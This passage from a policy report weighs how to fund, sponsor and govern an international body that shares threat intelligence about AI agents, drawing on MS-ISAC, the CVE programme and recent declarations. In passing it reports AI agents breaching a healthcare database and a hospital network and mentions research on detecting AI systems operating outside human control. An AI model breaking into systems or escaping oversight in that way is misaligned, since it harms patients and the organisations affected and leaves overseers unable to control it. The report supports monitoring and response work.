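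| Compulsory levy | Legislators and regulators | Companies beyond the law's reach | Slowly, because the law has to change |

**Fees** exclude fewer organisations if they depend on each organisation's size. The Global Network Initiative, a membership body that includes technology companies, charges companies on a sliding scale by revenue, and observers pay 30% of the full fee. Crossref's *The GEM program year three and program expansion for 2026* explains that Crossref, which registers academic publications, charges eligible members in the world's poorest countries nothing. For a threat-sharing body, revenue from AI and cloud services would be a fairer measure than total revenue, because a huge retailer may have only a small cloud business.

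**In-kind contributions** save cash but can be hard to replace. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the ACE's analysis to need a lot of computing and storage, and suggest that members supply both, as Google does for the GSE. This is fairly harmless for fraud signals, but a body for AI agents might have to store evidence about its host's agents or those of the host's competitors. It should encrypt its records, hold the keys itself, keep a copy with another provider and require a year's notice before support ends.

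Such support can end quickly. Cisco was for years the main backer of Shadowserver, a non-profit that gives network owners free reports on security problems. When Cisco ended its support in 2020, Shadowserver had only a few months to move its data centre. Newmark's donations helped pay for the move.

**Philanthropy** is quick and can come with few conditions, but the sums are usually small. Shadowserver (2023) reported a $500,000 grant from Newmark, which brought his donations to $1.4 million over three years. At that rate of about $470,000 a year, a body with a $20 million annual budget would need more than 40 such donors. Philanthropy is better suited to paying for the first year or two. A founder should also check whether a donor's fortune is in AI companies' shares, since the money would then be less independent than it looks.

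**Government grants** can be much larger. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among AI security priorities. These partnerships would let governments and AI companies jointly fund security that no organisation could achieve alone. Some of the researchers disclosed that this recommendation, unlike the one on sharing, could help their own business. The economic case still holds because it rests on who benefits. But governments sometimes withdraw such money with little warning, so depending on a single government is risky.

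**A pooled fund** spreads that risk. If five states each pay $2 million towards a $20 million budget, the body loses only a tenth of its income if one leaves. However, the states must all agree at the start on how much each will pay and what it will get in return. International bodies also struggle to attract money even when people want them. In the study that Tarre describes, 91% of anti-fraud leaders considered cross-border sharing essential, but most of the 37 platforms still concentrated on their home markets.

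**A levy** is the only source that deals directly with free-riding, because a company can't save money by staying out. The electricity industry's ISAC is already funded in a similar way. It belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which gets most of its money from charges that regulators approve and electricity suppliers have to pay.

A levy on AI companies' revenue would need only a tiny rate. If the companies it covered earned $200 billion a year from AI and cloud services, a rate of 0.01% would raise $20 million. But a levy needs a law, which could take years, and foreign companies would pay nothing under one country's law. A levy also wouldn't make companies share intelligence, so the body would still need a reciprocity rule. It could eventually replace the largest members' fees, but a founder can't rely on it to launch the body.

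### A $20 million budget

Suppose the body has 250 members and is funded entirely by membership fees. Ten large companies pay $1 million each ($10 million in total), 40 medium-sized ones pay $150,000 each ($6 million) and 200 small ones pay $20,000 each ($4 million).

Most of the $20 million budget would go on staff. A desk that is open day and night needs about five people for each seat, because a week has 168 hours and each person covers roughly 33 after holidays and training. Six seats need 30 people. Another 20 would work on research and software, and 20 more on law, privacy, security, member support and management, for a total of 70. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $14 million. The remaining $6 million has to pay for computing and the body's own security, and leave some savings.

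Judging by existing bodies' budgets, this is about the right scale. The ISAC for US state and local governments served many thousands of organisations and received roughly $27 million a year in federal money until the government stopped funding it in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which does far more testing and research than the body would, has a budget of around £66 million a year.

The budget would not cover a large network of honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers so analysts can study them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that a simple honeypot costs a few thousand dollars and a big organisation's full deployment costs tens of millions. The body should pay for such a network separately, or rely on the networks that some cloud companies already run.

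If two large members leave, income falls to $18 million. The other eight large members could fill the gap by paying $1.25 million each, or all the remaining members could pay 11% more. Either increase might lead another company to leave, especially since the body would also have lost the evidence that the first two supplied.

Giving the 200 small members free access would cost $4 million, twice as much as losing two large ones. The large and medium-sized members would have to pay 25% more to cover this. A cheaper version would waive the fee only for small members in poor countries and those whose evidence the analysts particularly need. If half the small members qualified, it would cost $2 million.

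If both things happen, income falls to $14 million. This covers the staff and nothing else, not even the computers they work on.

The table compares the all-fee budget with a mixed one, in which four states contribute and small members pay nothing.

| | All fees | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 large members | $10 million | $7 million |
| 40 medium-sized members | $6 million | $4 million |
| 200 small members | $4 million | Free |
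| Four states, $2 million each | None | $8 million |
| Donors | None | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$20 million** | **$20 million** |
| If two large members leave | $18 million | $18.6 million |
| If one state leaves as well | No change | $16.6 million |

The mixed budget is better for a body with a public-security mandate. It lets small hosts and hospitals join, and it would still cover the staff if two large companies and a state withdrew. Governments supply 40% of the money, which is a risk, but no single state supplies more than 10% and no company more than 3.5%. In-kind contributions should count towards these shares at their market price. Otherwise the body could depend on the computers of a company that pays only a modest fee.

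Either version needs a reserve. A reserve of $10 million, or half a year's spending, would let the all-fee body cover the $6 million drop for 20 months while it looked for other money. Building that reserve by saving a tenth of its income each year would take five years, so a founder should ask donors and governments for most of it at the start, as a one-off payment.

### Money from outside the industry

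The members that pay most would often be the ones whose agents cause the incidents. Suppose a large company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, and the company wants the body to wait a week before warning anyone. The director knows that the company pays $1 million a year and can leave at the next renewal, which could affect the decision even if the company never threatens to leave.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, and interviewed 14 experts in security, investigations and AI safety. Their paper, *Signals in the Noise*, calls sustained funding from outside the industry the "highest-leverage structural intervention" available. They want an international monitor that is independent of the leading AI developers and of any single country's jurisdiction, and think it could start now on philanthropic money.

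Bollinger and colleagues' monitor would rely largely on public information, such as conversations with AI systems that users post online and public records of internet infrastructure, so much of its work wouldn't need the companies' cooperation. The threat-sharing body would need records from the companies. Outside money would let it ignore a company's threat to stop paying, but the company could still stop sending records. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that companies hold many of the most telling traces, and they call for formal data-sharing arrangements. Their methods had not been tested against real incidents when they published in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

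There are also good reasons to keep some industry funding. Companies that pay are more likely to complain when alerts are late or useless. It would also be odd for taxpayers to cover the whole cost of watching for trouble caused by the products of some of the world's richest companies.

The best compromise is to restrict the outside money to named jobs that paying members have the least reason to support. In the mixed budget, the four states' $8 million would cover the warning desk's 30 staff ($6 million) and research into tracing agents ($2 million). Even if every large company left, the desk could still take reports from victims and warn others, though it would have much less evidence.

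The states should commit funding for at least five years, and their agreements should end in different years so that the body doesn't lose all its funding at once. Many governments can't legally promise money beyond their next budget. Those governments should pay several years' contributions in advance into an account that only the body can draw on.

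## Whether a national government should sponsor it, and which

The mixed budget relies on $8 million a year from governments, so a founder needs to know which governments would keep paying and what they would expect in return. Public sponsorship means that one or more governments give a body lasting support through funding and a contract, though others may operate it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues favour this for the ACE. They propose that industry run the exchange, that one or more governments pay for it, and that the contract commit it to protecting the public.

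### What a sponsor brings

The contract that comes with government sponsorship may matter as much as the money. It could, for example, require the body to send a warning within 24 hours to any hospital it can identify, member or not. A body funded by fees could quietly drop that service in a bad year, because a non-member hospital isn't a customer. A government sponsor could withhold payment until the warnings resumed, but only if someone in the sponsoring ministry kept checking that they were being sent.

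Governments also have secret intelligence. An agency may know which group is behind a campaign or what it plans to do next, which no company can work out from its own records. To pass this intelligence on, a government needs people in the private sector with security clearances. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had 1,991 of these clearances active in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Secret intelligence would help less with control incidents, which have no hostile group behind them.

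Finally, governments have authority. Police can seize a server, and diplomats can ask another country to shut one down.

But the body could get intelligence and police help without taking a government's money. In 2025 the US government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments. CISA and other federal partners still planned to share threat data with it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. Police also take reports from organisations they don't fund. The case for sponsorship therefore rests mainly on money and the mandate.

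### What could go wrong

Governments sometimes cut a programme's budget for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Government sponsorship would also worry people who care about privacy. Users may assume that the sponsoring government's police can read their chatbot conversations, and model providers may withhold records to reassure them.

A sponsor might also favour its own country. Suppose the analysts trace an agent in a foreign ministry's network to the sponsor's military. The body should warn the ministry, but its director might hesitate because the sponsor pays the salaries.

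Some sponsors would also be investigating the members. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian national healthcare database, and Australian leaders said they were considering a law enforcement response, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. If Australia had sponsored the body, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to send records of the breach to an organisation funded by a government that might prosecute the company.

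The last objection is that intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them. The best-known case is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA built around a Microsoft Windows flaw it had kept secret for years. In 2017 a group that had obtained the tool published it, and a month later attackers used it in WannaCry, an outbreak that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The body's analysts would sometimes see a new flaw before the software's maker did, because an attacking agent would leave traces of using it. A sponsor with a large hacking programme would then have a reason to ask the analysts to keep the flaw secret for a few weeks.

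Any sponsoring government can cut the body's budget, but the objection about software flaws applies mainly to states with large cyber forces. A contract can reduce the other risks. Three US programmes show how these problems have worked out in practice.

### MS-ISAC after the money stopped

The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs MS-ISAC, which used federal money to offer free membership for more than 20 years. The US government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025, and MS-ISAC then relied on emergency funding until the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program* reported that the non-profit was paying more than $1 million a month to maintain services. CISA let the funding agreement expire on 30 September and began supporting state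 and local governments directly, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025).

MS-ISAC began charging fees, and most of its members left. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that it had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended and 5,618 in mid-June 2026, a fall of about 70%. All 56 US states and territories had belonged, and only 23 remained.

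Some states had already passed their budgets for the year and couldn't find the money in time. Washington State left because of a deficit. Its departure cut off nearly 500 local organisations. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided that membership wasn't worth the price. The people running a free service can go for years without learning which members don't think it's worth paying for.

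The 70% figure probably overstates the damage. Membership used to be free, so the old total is likely to have included many organisations that rarely read an alert. By June 2026, thousands of localities had neither cancelled nor started paying, and MS-ISAC was removing them, beginning with those that used few of its services. Just over half of the remaining members belong because 15 states pay for all their localities, although the Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together* presents the remaining membership as a show of commitment.

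MS-ISAC's supply of intelligence fell much less than its membership. In June it was still collecting data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, both down slightly. John Gilligan, who runs the non-profit, told Cybersecurity Dive that the information was as good as before. He has an interest in saying so because he needs to attract paying members, but the claim is plausible. Federal money had paid for only about 200 of the sensors, according to the Center for Internet Security, and members had bought the rest.

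MS-ISAC therefore lost a much larger share of the organisations it protected than of its ability to detect attacks. The same would probably happen to a threat-sharing body for AI agents, because large AI companies could afford to stay while hospitals and small hosts dropped out. The body's public-security mandate exists largely to protect those hospitals and small hosts.

Some federal money may now return indirectly, because state and local governments can spend a federal cybersecurity grant on membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring direct funding. But the headline of the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026)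 suggests that MS-ISAC was still adjusting more than a year after the money ended.

The non-profit has also started a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local governments use the company's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*. This is reasonable for MS-ISAC, but a body that had to report on OpenAI's agents would need to be more careful about accepting the company's help if it lost a public sponsor.

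### How the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a bank in Japan and a software maker in Brazil know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire. No new flaws would be added after 16 April, although the existing list would stay online, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). MITRE expected damage to national vulnerability databases, security products and incident response. On the evening before the contract expired, CISA used an option to extend it by 11 months. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the value of the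 expiring contract at $57.8 million.

The CVE catalogue never stopped, but alternatives appeared almost immediately. eSecurity Planet reported that members of CVE's board had announced a foundation to make the programme less dependent on a single government sponsor. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. If competing schemes give the same flaw two numbers and defenders don't know it, they lose time.

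The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and that CVE's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Its sources say CVE used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget but now has protected funding there. DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reports that in June 2026 there were also plans to write CISA's role into law through an amendment to the defence bill.

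CISA was still steering the programme in the autumn. In September it published a framework for improving the quality of the catalogue's data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Two months later, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examined what the change would mean for businesses.

Outsiders can't easily judge how secure the new arrangement is, because the contract is secret. MITRE has refused one board member's repeated requests for it. The 24-member board mainly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the new foundation, told CSO Online that a programme claiming to serve the public good has to show how it measures that good.

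The scare also weakened foreign confidence in the programme. The EU's cybersecurity agency still takes part in CVE, but it has launched its own system for identifying flaws. A source close to CVE told CSO Online that some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a programme the US government funds. That data is mostly about flaws that will soon be public, so Europeans would have much more reason to worry about sharing chat logs.

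The United States' rescue of CVE is some evidence that it will save a programme everyone relies on. A new body wouldn't have that protection in its early years, when few companies would notice if it closed.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service (AIS) lets computers exchange technical signs of an attack, such as suspicious internet addresses, without waiting for a person to write a report. It had nearly everything a founder might want from a sponsor. The law requires the government to provide a service of this kind, and the 2015 Act protects companies that use it properly. The service is free, and CISA spends about $1 million a month on it.

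The inspector general's figures show what happened.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. Even within the sponsoring government, the number of participants fell from 52 to 18, although the White House had told federal agencies in 2016 to take part.

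The sharing figures depend heavily on one or two organisations. Sharing collapsed in 2022 mostly because a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items left. It recovered in 2024 mostly because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and provided 89% of the public collection. If that platform leaves, the total will probably collapse again.

The DHS Office of Inspector General blames CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. That may be right, but the auditors had little evidence about why participants left. They asked 135 participants for their views and only 10 replied, all of them private organisations. Those 10 found the service useful, but satisfied users are more likely to answer.

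Steady funding and a legal mandate kept AIS running, but it still lost participants. A sponsored body would still need to give members something useful in return. Its sponsor should judge it by how quickly it warns victims and how many members send evidence that leads to a match. The number of signals shared is a poor measure because a single new contributor can multiply it by ten.

### The United States as sponsor

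Mittelsteadt and colleagues call the United States the most natural sponsor. Many of the largest cloud and AI companies are based there, and it already runs basic parts of the world's cybersecurity infrastructure, such as the National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE's entries. The companies' location is a strong argument, because a government can more easily bring together companies based in its own country, and the body needs these companies' records most.

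The National Vulnerability Database is a weaker precedent for government sponsorship than it looks. In April 2025 The Stack described it as arguably in an even worse crisis than CVE. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recognise the funding problem and suggest a trusted middle power or a group of states as alternative sponsors.

They also have four reservations about a national AI-ISAC. Three are the worries described earlier about uncertain budgets, companies' reluctance to share chat logs and a limited view of other countries. The fourth is that it might take on too many kinds of risk and spread its resources too thinly.

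They wrote this about a centre that the government would lead. If the US government instead paid for an international body run by industry, a narrow contract could keep the body focused, and foreign members could give it more information about what happens abroad. The worries about money and trust would remain, given MS-ISAC's experience with funding and Europe's unease about relying on CVE.

The US government's actions in 2026 give a founder little reason to expect an offer of sponsorship. The government's own AI-ISAC shows no sign of opening. Security executives in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency* say CISA has lost about a third of its staff in 18 months and is ending six free assessment programmes for critical infrastructure. The executives criticised the cuts, although their firms might gain from them.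 One also pointed out that nobody has published figures on how many operators used the assessments.

The US government has also stayed out of the two main international declarations on AI safety in late 2026. On the day of the first, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Hugging Face incident on the company's management, not on a group of AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. He pointed to President Trump's idea of appointing an AI official who could set boundaries. If the problem is bad management at American companies, the natural remedy is domestic oversight, and funding an international body becomes harder to justify.

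The US could still contribute later. The body should accept a US contribution on the same terms as anyone else's, but a founder shouldn't wait for it.

### Singapore and other middle powers

A middle power is a state with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Singapore has come closest to volunteering to sponsor the body. At an online meeting of world leaders on 28 October 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents.

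Wong suggested that countries first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider framework only after learning what works. Taking part would be voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions could lead the work, according to CNA.

He wants to include near misses, as aviation does. According to The Straits Times, he reasons that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures. Many of these wouldn't trigger existing reporting rules. The pilot could therefore gather evidence from firms that deploy agents, a group the ACE proposal left out. It could also settle what counts as a near miss.

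The pilot would be much less useful against attackers because, like SAFE, it would depend on somebody recognising a failure first. Wong didn't propose analysts who would compare suspicious fragments within hours. Reports of his speech mention no budget, start date or partner countries. The pilot is a cheap way to test part of the body's work, and a founder should offer to help run it, but Singapore has not yet offered to sponsor anything permanent.

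Singapore would have some advantages as a sponsor. It has good working relations with both Washington and Beijing, and $20 million a year is a small sum for a rich state. Staff at its Cyber Security Agency reviewed the ACE proposal and already know it well. But Singapore has less intelligence to offer than the United States and far less authority over American companies. A body that depended on Singapore alone would also be left without a government sponsor if Singapore withdrew.

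US companies could lose the 2015 Act's protection if a foreign government controlled the body. The contract could therefore have Singapore pay for results, but it should not let Singapore direct the analysts.

Other middle powers also have drawbacks as sponsors. Canada and Australia, for example, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. A company worried about its records reaching the NSA would not be much reassured if Canada funded the body instead.

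### A group of states

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the call.

*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a declaration in which world leaders called on AI companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify that companies meet them, and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't create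 an agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

The organisers had different ideas about what should come next. Stubb told Politico that he would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open because some people are wary of the UN. Støre wanted the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to play a larger part. Both views appear in InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

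A founder should keep the threat-sharing body separate from anything like Stubb's agency, because companies would be as guarded with an inspector as they are with a regulator. The same governments could pay for both, under different contracts and with different staff.

Support grew quickly after September. By the October meeting where Wong proposed his pilot, leaders of 11 more countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed the declaration. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a second text. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

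The Paris text comes much closer to the body's work. The signatories committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and called rapid alerts essential. They saw value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other warning signs, both among companies and with governments, and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". That wording is cautious even for a diplomatic text, and the text contains no pledge of money.

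The list of companies is more encouraging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face all signed even though the US government did not, so American companies may be willing to work with a body that other governments sponsor. Google, Amazon and Meta did not sign, and the body would need them too, especially for their cloud and model records.

Singapore and Germany backed the September declaration but did not sign the Paris text, so the supporting governments are still a loose group. But the mixed budget needs only four states to pay $2 million each, and at least six have backed both texts: Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Asking Sierra Leone for $2 million would be unreasonable, but the other five could easily afford it.

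| | United States | Singapore | Group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Could pay the whole budget, but ended MS-ISAC's funding in 2025 | Could afford it, but has made no offer | $2 million each would be enough; none pledged |
| Secret intelligence | The most | Limited | Varies by state |
| Authority over AI companies | Strongest, since most of the largest are American | Weak outside its territory | Moderate, partly through EU law |
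| Likely trust among foreign companies | Low | Fairly high | Fairly high, but lower if Five Eyes members dominate |
| Position in late 2026 | Outside both declarations | Has proposed a reporting pilot | Exploring a cooperation mechanism |

A group of states is the best sponsor because the body could survive losing one of them. But a group will be the slowest to organise, so a founder should ask two or three governments to begin with Singapore's pilot and let others join later, which the United States could also do.

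### When a large sponsor leaves

Suppose one government pays 60% of the body's $20 million annual budget, then leaves without notice. The body loses $12 million a year, or $1 million a month, so a $6 million reserve covers the gap for six months.

This is very close to what happened to MS-ISAC. Its parent organisation covered a similar monthly cost for about six months after the March cut, which wasn't long enough for many states and localities to find the money for fees.

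To replace the sponsor's money, the other funders would have to raise their combined contribution from $8 million to $20 million a year, and some would leave instead. If the director immediately cut spending by a quarter, the yearly gap would fall to $7 million and the reserve would cover it for about ten months. If nobody filled the gap, the remaining $8 million would pay for the 30 staff on the warning desk and leave $2 million for computers and security. The body could still take reports and warn victims, but it would lose most of the research and analysis that links scattered evidence.

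The table shows how long the same $6 million reserve lasts, depending on the share the departing sponsor pays. The last column assumes the sponsor gives a year's notice and keeps paying during that year.

| Sponsor's share | Yearly gap | Reserve lasts | With a year's paid notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $12 million | 6 months | 18 months |
| 40% | $8 million | 9 months | 21 months |
| 30% | $6 million | 12 months | 24 months |
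| 15% | $3 million | 24 months | 36 months |
| 10% | $2 million | 36 months | 48 months |

A founder should aim for the body to have at least 24 months to replace a sponsor that leaves. Governments usually plan spending a year ahead, and the body would need time to persuade a new sponsor before that planning began. If a single sponsor agreed to keep paying for a year after giving notice, it could provide up to 30% of the budget and still leave the body with 24 months.

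But sponsors may leave together, for instance after a recession or a political row. If the body wants 24 months even after losing its two largest sponsors, those two can provide no more than 30% between them, or 15% each. The four states in the mixed budget pay 10% each, well within this limit. If all four left at once without notice, the reserve would last nine months.

### Terms for the contract

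The following terms would limit most of the damage a sponsor could do, either by leaving or by staying.

1. No sponsor provides more than 15% of the budget, counting in-kind contributions at their market price. The limit can be 30% for the first two years, while the body looks for more sponsors.
2. A sponsor gives at least 12 months' notice before it leaves, and the body already holds the money for those months.
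3. The body keeps a reserve of at least $6 million and spends it only when a funder leaves or fails to pay.
4. A sponsor receives the same alerts as everyone else, at the same time. It can't see raw data, read alerts in advance or delay them.
5. The ministry that pays is not the one that investigates AI companies. If a sponsor's police or regulators want a member's records, they ask the member or go to court.
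6. The body tells a member about any legal demand for its records, unless the law forbids this, and publishes the number of demands each year.
7. When the analysts confirm a new software flaw, they tell the software's maker immediately. The sponsor doesn't hear about it first.
8. The sponsor can check whether the body is meeting its duties to the public, but it can't direct the analysts' daily work.
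9. The body publishes the contract, including its end date and the measures of success.
10. If a sponsor leaves, the body keeps its name, software and records.

These terms can't stop a government from using a court order or a new law to force the body to hand over records it keeps in that country. The analysts should therefore delete raw data as soon as they no longer need it, and the body should always be able to operate outside a sponsor's territory.

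Some governments will refuse to sign all ten terms. A founder can reasonably compromise on the 15% limit, because a body that starts with one large sponsor can find others later. The terms on data and software flaws are much harder to give up. If companies learn that a sponsor has been reading their customers' conversations, they will stop sending records, and a later change to the contract is unlikely to bring them back.

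## Who governs the body

A contract can forbid a sponsor to delay an alert, but the body's staff still have to refuse if a minister asks for a delay. How easily they can refuse depends on the body's legal form, where its analysts work and who sits on its board.

### Seven kinds of sharing group

Sedenberg and Dempsey, whose interviews cast doubt on the 2015 Act, also sorted American sharing groups into seven types. The last column of the table is partly an interpretation of their evidence.

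| Type | Example | Who sets the rules | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by government | Automated Indicator Sharing | Lawmakers and agencies | Companies fear regulators and bad publicity |
| Prompted by government, run by industry | ISACs | A non-profit, through contracts with members | Members share less freely as the group grows |
| Started by companies | Cyber Threat Alliance | Member companies | Small firms may have too little to contribute |
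| Small groups of vetted individuals | Operations Security Trust | The individuals, who vouch for newcomers | The group can't grow much |
| Open platforms | Spamhaus | Whoever manages the platform | Attackers can read it too |
| Security products | Antivirus software | The vendor | Customers have no say |
| Outsourced security services | Firms that monitor clients' networks | The vendor | Customers have no say |

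Researchers have found a clear trade-off between a group's size and how much sensitive information its members share. The sender must trust that nobody will use the information against it, and the recipient must trust that the information is sound. In some groups, members must also believe that the others are contributing about as much as they are.

Sedenberg and Dempsey think any organisation can build some of this trust by vetting its members, checking what they submit or requiring everyone to contribute. They also argue that different groups should do different jobs, and that a single government hub is unrealistic. Their study describes how groups work, which can help a founder spot likely problems, but it doesn't measure which type stops the most attacks.

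### Five legal forms

**A member-owned non-profit** is the usual choice. Antivirus companies formed the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014, and it became a non-profit with its own management in 2017. Companies also started ThreatExchange, but it stayed under Facebook's control. By October 2017, nobody had updated its homepage for over a year, according to Sedenberg and Dempsey. That is weak evidence that the service was neglected, but a body owned by one company depends on that company's continued interest. A member-owned non-profit doesn't depend on a single company, though the members who fund it usually also choose its board.

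**A project hosted by an existing foundation** can start fastest. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted SAFE, began on 27 July 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* that it had moved from Nvidia's leadership to the Linux Foundation by 2 September. Those five weeks understate how long such a move would usually take, because the foundation had been a partner from the beginning.

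Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that the alliance doesn't look like an Nvidia project. That is plausible, but a neutral host can't make the most important companies join, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member. A host that mostly supports open software would also need separate staff and systems to keep chat logs secret.

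**An association in a neutral country** can combine private control with legal immunities. The International Committee of the Red Cross is legally a private Swiss association, but under a 1993 agreement Switzerland gives it immunity from lawsuits and protects its archives from searches. The Red Cross was 130 years old at the time and had a role under the Geneva Conventions, so a new body might wait years for similar terms or never get them. Legal immunity also doesn't stop hackers, who in 2022 accessed Red Cross data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

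The country where the body is based affects who can join. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit that connects response teams around the world, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export restrictions. A body that wants Chinese companies in its outer ring could face the same problem if it were based in the US. Basing it in Switzerland would help only partly, because its American members would still have to follow US law.

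**A government contractor** can also start quickly. After the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency took only weeks to set up the CERT Coordination Center at a Carnegie Mellon University institute that already had a defence contract. Contractors' staff can hold security clearances, but police can easily obtain contractors' records. In 2016 a US judge confirmed that investigators had subpoenaed data from the same institute's defence-funded research on Tor, a network that hides users' identities. A model provider would worry that investigators could get its customers' conversations in the same way.

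**A treaty organisation** can have the strongest immunities, but it usually takes the longest to build. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for governing AI, reports criticism that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be too slow a model. Governments founded the agency in 1957, gave it a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and strengthened its verification powers in 1997.

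Governments can agree on treaties faster in a crisis. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. But the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for 29 years by then, and the convention requires governments to report accidents, not rival companies to share their customers' records.

| Legal form | Time to set up | Independence | Immunities | Ability to hold secrets |
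|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member-owned non-profit | Months | Good from governments, weaker from members | None of its own | Good, but courts can demand records |
| Hosted project | Weeks | Depends on the host | None of its own | Weak until it has separate systems |
| Association in a neutral country | Weeks to form, perhaps years to get immunities | Good | Possible by agreement with the host country | Good, and better with immunities |
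| Government contractor | Weeks, if a contract exists | Weak from the government | Usually few | Good for classified information, poor for users' privacy |
| Treaty organisation | Usually years | Good from companies, weak from governments | Strong | Good, but depends on which governments have access |

A founder should start with a hosted project and move it to an association in a neutral country within about two years. From the beginning, the hosting agreement should require the name, software and records to move with the project. During the hosted stage, members should send only edited records. A treaty organisation isn't worth waiting for, and US companies could lose the 2015 Act's protection under one.

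The body wouldn't need to hold much classified information, because it could ask a government to give classified technical indicators to a few companies with security clearance. Sedenberg and Dempsey describe a US programme that does this with only four companies, AT&T, CenturyLink, Verizon and Leidos, which use the indicators to protect many customers.

### Following one alert

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest three structures for the ACE: one centre, a federation of offices with a central analyst, and separate national bodies. These structures differ most when an alert is urgent.

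Suppose an agent starts copying patient records from the hospital in Lyon at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. A US model provider has one piece of evidence and a cloud host in Singapore has another. Each company takes ten minutes to send its piece, and analysts need half an hour to compare the two. Each handoff between offices takes an hour, because someone has to read the case and check what they may pass on. These times are illustrative.

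With **one centre**, both pieces of information go to the same analysts, who find the match and alert the French national response team. The team phones the hospital an hour and 40 minutes after the companies noticed something odd. But if the centre's systems fail that night, nobody finds the match.

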